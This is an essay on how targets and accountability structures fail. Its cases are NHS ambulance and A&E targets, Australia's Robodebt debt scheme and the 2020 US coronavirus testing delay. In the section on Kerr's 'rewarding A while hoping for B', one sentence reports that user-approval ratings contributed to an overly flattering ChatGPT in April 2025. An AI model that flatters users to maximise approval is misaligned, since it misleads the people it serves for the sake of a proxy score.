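| Standard | Weight in the star ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Trusts meeting it, 2003–04 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
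| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 minutes (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor indicator | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

A year later, 26 trusts met the first standard. Trusts improved most where doing so protected their rating. But the service for less urgent calls got only slightly worse, so the gains for category A can't have come mainly from making that service worse.

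Wales had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings, and its ambulance service never met it. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65 per cent and then to 60, much as NASA had revised its limit for O-ring damage, but the service missed those targets too. The ambulance service spent more per head than rural services in England. Bevan and Hamblin also cite research that found total funding did not explain the differences between the four countries' health services.

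### False records

Some of the improvement existed only in the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found that one ambulance service had been "correcting" response times of just over eight minutes to just under. It then examined the records of every ambulance trust in England. If nobody alters the times, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. At about a third of trusts it dropped suddenly after eight minutes, and in the worst cases there was a tall spike at the threshold. To judge whether a drop was too large to be chance, the inspectors predicted the number of calls between eight and nine minutes from those recorded between seven and eight. One trust had a spike at every minute because its staff were rounding the times, which was careless but not dishonest.

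Bevan and Hamblin report that inspectors estimated the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6 per cent. Performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999, so most of the improvement at the better trusts was probably real.

Reclassifying calls was another way to cheat. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category after the job was over. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. But each trust decided for itself what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, a wider range than differences in patients' illnesses could explain. In 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had recategorised calls afterwards.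 Auditors later found that control room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls in 2005 and 2006. Inspectors had already identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since then.

Emergency departments' figures look doubtful too. Officially, 96 per cent of patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours there, but in a survey only 77 per cent said they had, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misremember or start counting from a different moment, but their answers suggest that the improvement was real but much smaller than the official figures showed.

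Bevan and Hood blame the government for much of this. It relied on figures from the organisations it was judging and never audited them systematically, and ministers who wanted good news had little reason to check more closely. When the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found errors in the waiting-list data at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

### True records and honest effort

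Other tactics left the record accurate. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours, since timing began only when they came through the door. While the ambulances queued, they could not answer other calls. To meet a separate rule that emergency patients must reach a bed within twelve hours, one trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Family doctors had to offer appointments within 48 hours, and many stopped booking any further ahead. Blair was evidently baffled when a voter complained to him about this during the 2005 election campaign. In each case everyone obeyed the rule and patients were worse off, which is a very pure form of Merton's goal displacement.

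Elsewhere, staff did more of the work that the targets measured. Some ambulance trusts reportedly moved vehicles from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. In the worst example, from a parliamentary report that Bevan and Hood cite, an eye clinic met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, and probably more. Seeing the new patients was useful work, and the clinic could meet its target without anyone lying.

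False recording and misdirected effort need different remedies. An auditor can catch a manager who alters a recorded time, but an audit of the eye clinic's figures would have confirmed that it was meeting its target.

### Why effort follows the measure

In 1975 the American management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* that managers often reward the behaviour they complain about. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Orphanage directors are supposed to find homes for children, but their budgets and prestige depend on how many children they keep, which gives them a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for simple, objective measures and for behaviour that is easy to see. The same problem can arise wherever people use a score as a proxy for what they want, as with the user-approval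 ratings that contributed to OpenAI's release of an overly flattering ChatGPT in April 2025.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a similar idea mathematically in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. Working harder at one task makes it more tiring to work at the others. A bonus for speed therefore makes care more tiring, because the worker puts more effort into speed, even if the employer never meant to discourage care.

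Suppose the employer can measure speed but not care. The best bonus for a unit of speed is then

bonus = (value of speed − *s* × value of care) / (1 + *R*)

Here the values are what one more unit of speed or care is worth to the employer, and *s* is the care that the worker gives up for each extra unit of speed. *R* is larger when the measure is noisier or the worker dislikes risk more. If the lost care is worth as much as the gained speed, the best bonus is zero. In the extreme case, where speed replaces care hour for hour and the result is worthless without some of both, a flat wage is better than any bonus. This conclusion depends on Holmström and Milgrom's stated assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, which is reasonable for nurses.

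An invented example shows how misleading the measure can be. A department splits ten hours of staff time between speed, *a*, and care, *b*, and the outcome for patients is √(*ab*). An even split gives an outcome of 5. Managers then set a target for speed alone, and staff move to nine hours of speed and one of care. Measured speed rises by 80 per cent, from 5 to 9, while the outcome falls to √(9 × 1) = 3.

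A related problem is described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed it when British governments tried to control inflation through the money supply. The law holds that a pattern in past figures is likely to break down when officials start using it to steer people, because the people who produce the figures then change what they do. The eight-minute target rested on such a pattern. A Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped found that 6 per cent of those whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that this would rise to between 8 and 10 per cent if crews arrived within eight minutes or five. The government therefore expected the target to save as many as 1,800 lives a year. But the study used response times that nobody had a reason to falsify. Once managers' jobs depended on meeting the target,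 some of the faster responses existed only in the records and did not improve patients' chances of survival.

The English waiting-time figures became less reliable under the targets, but they still reflected large changes in how long people waited. A popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong for this case.

### Evidence that the target did good

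Stories of cancelled appointments show that targets can do harm, but not whether they do more harm than good. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman looked for harm in data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They distinguished between hospitals taking effort away from unmeasured work and hospitals making measured work look better than it was. They found that A&E waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted.

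This is a serious challenge to the critics, who often cite the four-hour target. If the target had done severe damage in most hospitals, a study of every trust in the country should have found some sign of it. The stories could still be true, because problems at a handful of badly run hospitals could easily go unnoticed in national data, and a trust's figures might not show how long patients had waited in ambulances outside.

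Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye asked whether the target changed how many patients died. They used what economists call a bunching design, which here focuses on the patients whom doctors hurried out just before the deadline. Without a target, the time that patients spend in A&E should follow a smooth curve through the four-hour mark. In the English records, far more patients leave just before four hours than such a curve would predict, and fewer leave just after. Researchers can estimate the curve from patients whose visits ended well away from four hours, and use the difference between the curve and the records to work out how much sooner the hurried patients left. They can then compare what happened to these patients with what the curve would have predicted.

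*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Their mortality fell by 14 per cent. As an invented example, if 50 in every thousand would have died without the target, about 43 would have died with it.

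A 21-minute cut in waiting seems a surprisingly small change to have saved these patients, and the extra treatment might have saved them instead. In a VoxEU column, the three economists reported that mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, not in those whose admissions rose most. This suggests that shorter waits saved lives, though they conceded that the comparison does not prove cause. An earlier version of the paper reached the same conclusion by analysing how ill the patients were and how crowded the hospitals were.

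Bevan and Hood had listed the bunching before four hours among the signs of gaming. Gruber and his colleagues studied the same bunching and found fewer deaths. False records could not have produced that result, so at least some patients must really have left earlier. The estimate depends on the assumption that the curve would have been smooth without the target, and on a good adjustment for doctors' choices about whom to hurry. It also covers only patients whose own visits the target shortened, so it would miss harm to somebody in a queuing ambulance or on a neglected ward. But it is the best evidence available on how the target affected patients, and it favours the target.

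Later research also suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. Hospitals usually have other problems on days when patients wait that long, so the delays may not have caused all of these deaths.

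### When a crude target beats discretion

Holmström and Milgrom's model can show when targets help, although it is sometimes taken as an argument against all targets. Suppose that before the target, staff in the invented department spent one hour on speed and nine on care, which gave an outcome of 3. A speed target that moved them to six hours on speed and four on care would raise the outcome to about 4.9, even though the target didn't measure care.

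English hospitals before 2001 were probably in something like this position. Waits had stayed long for decades, and hardly anyone in charge had faced consequences. Critics tend to compare the target with conscientious doctors who weigh each patient's needs, rather than with that record. Wales and Scotland trusted their services to improve once they knew how they were doing, and they did worse than England on waiting times. A crude target is likely to be better than discretion if people have been neglecting the thing it measures, if that thing matters in its own right, and if something else protects what the target leaves out. In emergency departments, all three were partly true. Delay is dangerous there, and doctors hurrying to meet the deadline still had their training and consciences to guide them. At the eye clinic, nothing protected the patients waiting for follow-up appointments.

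It also helps if the measure is hard to falsify. Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets but adding regular audits of the data, unannounced visits, and some uncertainty about what the government would check and when, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. Bevan and Hamblin added that if nobody bothers to cheat a system, probably nobody takes it seriously. That seems right, but it is a reason to pay for auditors from the start, which the government failed to do.

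### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of targets most often cite Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Two inquiries led by the barrister Robert Francis, which reported in 2010 and 2013, examined the care patients received there between 2005 and 2009. Patients lay in soiled sheets, went without food or could not reach their water. In the emergency department, receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients as they arrived. Managers pressed so hard for the four-hour target that doctors left seriously ill patients to treat minor cases about to breach it, and staff moved patients into another unit to end their recorded wait. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the department, told Francis that colleagues regularly falsified waiting times.

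Francis found that the trust's leaders had put national waiting targets, a balanced budget and their application for foundation trust status ahead of acceptable care. They had cut more than 150 posts to save money. The trust won foundation status, which gave it more independence, in 2008, while the neglect continued. Newspapers wrote of between 400 and 1,200 excess deaths, but Francis thought it unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from the statistics.

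The target cannot be the whole explanation, because every other hospital in England had it too, and much of the worst neglect happened on wards where the four-hour limit did not apply. The lost nursing posts probably did more damage there. But the targets help explain why the board and its supervisors took so long to notice the neglect. They were watching budgets and waiting times, and had no equally prominent figure for whether patients could reach their water. Bevan and Hood had warned in 2006 that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. They cited a study that found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care.

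Stafford is also only partly a case of reasonable people following rules. No procedure makes it defensible to ignore a thirsty patient or falsify a record. A better example is the doctor whom a manager sends to treat a sprained ankle before the patient's wait exceeds the limit. After the second inquiry, the government legally required NHS organisations to tell patients when their care had harmed them.

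### The standard today

The four-hour limit is still in the NHS Constitution, a statement of what patients can expect, more than twenty years after the star ratings ended. Its threshold is 95 per cent, which the NHS last met in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (September 2026) reports that performance fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9 per cent in 2025–26. NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets since 2023. It missed the March 2026 target of 78 per cent by less than a percentage point, according to NHS Providers' *Activity Tracker* (2026). The latest target is 85 per cent by 2028–29.

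In July 2026, major emergency departments dealt with 61.7 per cent of patients within four hours, compared with 96.8 per cent at urgent treatment centres, which see minor cases, according to NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions July 2026 Statistical Commentary* (2026). None of the 120 trusts with a major department reached 95 per cent. Fourteen trusts did not report four-hour figures while they tested other measures between 2019 and 2023, but they have since returned to the four-hour measure.

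In September NHS England announced that a record 5.46 million of 7.27 million patients had got through A&E within four hours over the summer (*Busiest summer ever for NHS*, 2026). But in July the share within four hours was one percentage point lower than a year earlier, and the number of patients who waited more than twelve hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them was up by a third, to about 1,530 a day. The four-hour figure does not distinguish between a patient who waits just over four hours and one who waits until morning.

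On an average day in May 2026, 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. NHS England now plans stronger accountability and financial incentives to speed up progress. The National Audit Office criticised NHS England for not adequately measuring whether admitted patients get the right treatment at the right time.

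## Australia's automated welfare debts, 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, calculated debts by a method that could produce large errors for anyone with uneven earnings, and government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began. Many officials were in a position to notice these problems and object. Most left the matter to somebody else, and a few deliberately misled people who asked about it.

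The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### A debt that did not exist

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits office, while employers report to the tax office, often giving only a total for the year. To compare the two, Robodebt divided the employer's total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported. This was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked only part of it.

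Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Spread over 26 fortnights, the A$26,000 becomes A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Under an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$50. The person in this example owes nothing, but the computer would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. Robodebt's 10 per cent penalty would bring this to A$6,435.

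Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same part-time wage all year. But Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, told the ANU Reporter that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was therefore most likely to penalise people who had taken the work the government encouraged.

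In 2014 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, found that averaging gave a different debt from a manual calculation in just over 95 per cent of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, but this is a very poor result for a method meant to replace manual calculation.

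### Who had to prove what

DHS had compared tax data with benefit records for years. It used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer reviewed each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide payment details. Officers averaged income only occasionally, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years and wanted to involve as few staff as possible. The employer's total now counted as proof of a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

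A false debt was hard to disprove. Some demands concerned earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and told compliance officers to direct them there too. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. DHS wrote to former recipients at whatever address it had on file, and averaged their income if they did not answer. Others logged on, saw the right employer and the right total for the year, and confirmed them. The person in the invented example would have triggered the false debt by truthfully confirming earnings of A$26,000.

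This was what Davies calls an accountability sink. A rule produced the debt, silence counted as agreement, and the staff people managed to reach could do little except send them back to the website. The burden of proof had shifted to recipients, much as it shifted to Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch, when the company had to prove that the shuttle was not ready. Unlike the recipients, Thiokol's engineers had their evidence in front of them.

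Robodebt's main fault was income averaging, which automation extended to many more people. For the first year, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also averaged the income of people who did not respond. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before DHS could raise any averaged debt, but the scheme remained unlawful. Compliance officers in earlier years had protected people by obtaining their payroll records, and merely having a person approve the average did not provide that protection. With automation, DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016.

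### How the proposal reached cabinet

DHS paid benefits and recovered debts, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and the law. The plan came from DHS's compliance branch, which was under pressure to do more reviews. In June 2014 the branch wrote that legislation was no barrier, citing a section that allowed averaging only in particular circumstances. Two of its officials, Ryman and Britton, explained that the department had always used averaging. Neither was a lawyer, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew at the time that the plan was unlawful.

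DSS asked its own lawyers, who advised that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", Information Age reported. An official named Brown, who had worried about the proposal almost from the start, testified that he had seen no need for outside legal advice. He thought the internal advice and the government's checks and balances should have stopped the proposal, according to SBS. But most of the people responsible for the later checks trusted the earlier ones.

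In January 2015 DSS sent its objections to DHS. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the compliance branch, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed the references to averaging and to new legislation from the draft brief for ministers. After further comments from DSS, the final version did mention that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

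Within two weeks the proposal no longer mentioned a need for legislation. The officials who drafted the cabinet paper left out averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". They still planned 866,857 reviews and expected to save A$1.1 billion. Holmes thought nobody closely involved could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. It was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), so ministers had little time to study each one.

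Several people could have asked what had happened to the legislation. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, said she had not known that DHS would go ahead with averaging. Holmes accepted this, but concluded that Wilson had avoided enquiring too closely because DHS resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal. Marise Payne, the minister for human services, relied on the paper's assurance, and Holmes thought she was entitled to do so. Morrison had read in February that the law would have to change, then read in March that no change was needed. Holmes found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he never asked why. Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, conceded that the paper was apt to mislead. She said her failure to correct it was an oversight, but Holmes did not believe that explanation.

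### Warnings from staff and lawyers

In mid-2015 DHS tried the process on 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the department had assumed in the budget. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but according to an email, Withnell said the brief would go no further.

This finding should have discredited the scheme's main defence, that averaging was a last resort. A policy official had supported averaging on that condition, after recipients had had a chance to report their earnings for each fortnight, and DHS repeated the phrase for years. But if most people do not answer, averaging becomes the normal outcome. By late January 2017 DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

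Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the new process did not collect the information she needed to work out a debt. In 2016 she told her supervisor, a help desk and then her director. On 25 January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to complain of media misrepresentations and assure them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income. Holmes found that Campbell never engaged with Taylor's concerns.

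By then newspapers were reporting many false debts. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services since 2016, made the system easier to use but kept income averaging. Holmes accepted that Tudge felt bound by cabinet's decision, although the paper cabinet had relied on did not mention averaging. A number of people with alleged debts killed themselves. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two whose families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a full review.

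DHS had no legal advice of its own on this use of averaging until January 2017, when its acting head asked for some. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, an in-house lawyer, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the government's central law office. The department did not consult it. Holmes found that Campbell stopped the work on legal advice because she feared that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, never warned her superiors of the risk in writing, and Holmes inferred that Musolino knew they did not want to hear it. At a hearing, Holmes remarked on a "certain passivity" among the department's lawyers, according to The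 New Daily (2023).

While the Ombudsman was investigating the scheme, DSS obtained a second opinion from one of the lawyers who had advised against averaging in 2014. She now wrote, without citing any law, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. DSS at first gave the Ombudsman only this second opinion. When he pressed for more, officials also sent the 2014 advice, with the false explanation that DHS had since changed its process. Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, then signed a letter stating that the scheme met legal requirements. He did not know about the 2014 advice and did not ask whether his department had any legal advice. The Ombudsman gave Pratt's letter substantial weight in his report of April 2017. Both departments then cited the report as independent evidence that the scheme was lawful, although it had relied on DSS's own assurance.

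### Rulings that settled one case at a time

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt, and several other rulings went the same way. DHS disagreed with these rulings, so under its agreements with DSS it should have referred them for a possible appeal. Instead it corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, but an appeal to the next level would have made them public, as The Canberra Times explained.

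Elizabeth Bundy, in charge of appeals at DHS, never read the March ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Musolino received summaries of the rulings and accepted that she had failed to set up a system to monitor the legal issues they raised.

This was probably the most effective part of the accountability sink. Anyone with the stamina to appeal could get a debt cancelled, so the safeguard seemed to work. But a ruling had no effect on the thousands of other debts based on the same error.

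In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at DHS, asked Musolino more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that officials could rely on the best available evidence. When a recipient, Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated it as nil, which avoided a ruling, but also asked the Solicitor-General for advice. In September he advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government conceded a second case, Amato, and stopped raising debts on averages alone.

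### What it cost

The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Running the scheme and winding it back cost about A$971 million, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Eureka Street put the net loss at A$565.2 million. It also reported that the scheme had demanded money from 526,000 people who did not owe it. This is probably an overstatement, since Holmes accepted that some recipients did owe something, though they could not find out how much.

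Recipients also sued. In a 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money it had wrongly taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The recipients' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million. About 125,000 people had registered, which gives an average of A$3,800 each. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but this seems to include cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect.

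### Structure and people

Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal government: Withnell, Wilson, Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, another DSS official. In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation.

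In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet paper, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the investigators blamed failings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise he had received misleading advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the findings also supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice.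 Holmes had rejected that evidence as untrue.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an official can do the job badly without being corrupt. Corrupt conduct in Australian law means, roughly, interfering with the honest or impartial performance of public duties, or breaching public trust. The Australian Public Service Commission also examined the conduct of sixteen people and found that some had breached the code of conduct. It observed that when leaders model poor practices, it takes "a particularly courageous public servant" to challenge them.

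Robodebt is therefore only partly a case of reasonable people following rules. The result was bad by the government's own standards, since a scheme meant to save money lost money. But the scheme probably could not have started in this form without deception. If cabinet had seen an honest paper, it would have had to consider changing the law retrospectively, which Holmes thought parliament and the public would have opposed.

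Deception explains less of why the scheme lasted. The false answers to the Ombudsman prolonged it, but DHS had the tribunal's rulings from early 2017 and only needed to take them seriously. As far as either inquiry found, most of the people who failed to do so did not lie. They avoided a question whose answer would have been inconvenient, or assumed that someone else had dealt with it. Thompson excuses officials only if their ignorance was excusable. Payne, who had a written assurance and no particular reason to doubt it, might pass this test. Bundy would not, because reading rulings was part of her job, and Pratt probably would not either.

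The division between the departments made avoidance easy, because DSS had the legal advice and DHS ran the scheme without any. Andrew Podger, a former senior public servant, examined the departments' culture, staff skills and communication with each other in his expert *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The division resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that some of the secrecy was deliberate. Withnell needed only to keep an objection among a few colleagues and change the wording of a draft. He would probably have found this harder if the lawyers and the scheme's designers had worked in the same department.

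### What changed afterwards

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, and several address particular points where the warnings had stopped. It recommended that officials who propose a budget measure state whether it needs new legislation and attach any legal advice on the question. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. The tribunal's successor should publish important social security rulings, and departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Where the government automates decisions, it should explain them in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. The anti-corruption investigators made no recommendations because the government had already carried out the Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

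Agencies have found it harder to learn from the tribunal's rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies, including the successor to DHS, and found that none had a public plan for learning from them. Agencies sometimes left the rulings to fairly junior lawyers and treated each as relevant only to the case it decided. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. This time the department made its position public, announcing in October that it would keep reviewing those debts according to its own interpretation of the law.

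## The delay of coronavirus testing in the United States in early 2020

Robodebt did harm because officials went ahead when they should have stopped, but a regulator can also do harm by withholding permission. In February 2020, while the new coronavirus was spreading in the United States, some laboratories there already had working tests for it. For most of that month, the federal government allowed them to use only one test on patients, a government kit that turned out to be faulty.

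The two agencies mainly responsible were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks diseases and helps states respond to them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical products may be sold. Both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Office of Inspector General later investigated them and published *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) and *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023).

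### From the genome to 29 February

China published the virus's genome on 10 January. The CDC usually makes the first American test for a new disease. It gave the job to a research laboratory that had two or three scientists and had never manufactured test kits. The lead scientist told managers that the work would need about 20 more people, and got about 13, some of them part-time. The World Health Organization was developing a test at the same time, but the CDC chose to make its own, partly because of American rules on approving tests.

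On 4 February the health secretary declared that the emergency justified using unapproved tests. This allowed the FDA to issue emergency use authorisations, which require a developer to show only that a test may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Normal approval requires reasonable assurance that a test is safe and effective. The FDA authorised the CDC's test the same day, one day after receiving the complete application.

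The declaration was meant to speed up testing, but it added a step for hospital and university laboratories. These laboratories often design tests for their own use, and the FDA had long claimed the power to regulate such "laboratory-developed tests" but had mostly chosen not to. During the emergency, it expected laboratories to obtain authorisation before using their own coronavirus tests on patients. Many did not realise this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*.

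The CDC sent its kits to 115 laboratories, most of them run by states and cities. Each had to check that the kit worked before using it on patients. By 10 February, ten laboratories had reported a problem with a component called N3, and two days later 26 had. The CDC and the FDA arranged for contractors to make new kits. The agencies also considered letting laboratories leave out N3, since its purpose was to catch related viruses in case the new one mutated. The FDA wanted data showing that the test would be accurate without N3, and agreed to the omission on 26 February.

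The FDA, meanwhile, assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing. It learned from news reports that the number was much smaller. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC said that seven were testing and assured the FDA that these and the CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. Three days later, the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asking him to let some of its members use their own tests.

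On 29 February the FDA changed its policy so that a laboratory qualified for complex work could start testing as soon as it had validated its own test and notified the agency. The laboratory then had to apply for authorisation within 15 working days. Also on 29 February, the FDA authorised a test from New York State, the first apart from the CDC's.

### Tests that laboratories could not use

*Preparing for the next pandemic*, a study based on interviews in Florida, quotes a state health official who recalled that "we sat on our hands" from 2 to 28 February. Officials there said they had heard they could lose federal laboratory funding if they used their own test. These accounts are recollections, but they fit the dates of the delay.

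In Seattle, the virologist Alex Greninger had a test ready and emailed his application to the FDA, then learned that he also had to send it by post. The FDA had always required paper copies, and it dropped the requirement later that month. Helen Chu, who ran a flu study in the same city, asked for permission to test her large collection of nasal swabs for the coronavirus. The New York Times reported in March that officials had refused because the people who gave the swabs had agreed only to flu research and the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients. On 25 February her team tested some of the swabs anyway and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad, which helped to show that it was already spreading locally.

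Test developers faced other obstacles besides the need for permission. Applicants had to show that their tests could detect the virus in samples from patients, and even the CDC had no such sample until it found an American case. Most developers had little access to samples, or to acceptable substitutes, until the middle or end of March. Of the 226 developers who told the inspector general's office that they had tried to get such material, 173 had found it difficult. Clinical laboratories also lacked experience with the FDA's paperwork, according to *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022*. Without the authorisation rule, laboratories would probably have done more testing in February, but not nearly enough for the whole country.

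### What each body was doing

The FDA required evidence that a test worked before patients relied on it. Two of its officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, argued in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* that false results in an emergency can harm patients and distort public decisions. A person with a false negative may go home and infect their family. A hospital's own test normally affects mostly that hospital's patients, but in an epidemic a bad test can lead a whole city to make bad decisions, so it was reasonable for the FDA to be stricter than usual. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* notes that the rule also helped commercial manufacturers enter the market, though it slowed the laboratories.

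The CDC followed its custom of designing one test and distributing it to public laboratories. This usually makes sense, because the CDC tends to get samples of a new virus first and because results from different states are easier to compare if everyone uses the same test. But the federal government had no plan for what to do if the first test failed.

The rule that public laboratories check each kit before using it worked as intended and kept a faulty test away from patients. The FDA normally dealt with a test's developers, not with the laboratories that used it. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it meant that the FDA learned of the laboratories' difficulties through the CDC, which had developed the faulty test. This fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy well.

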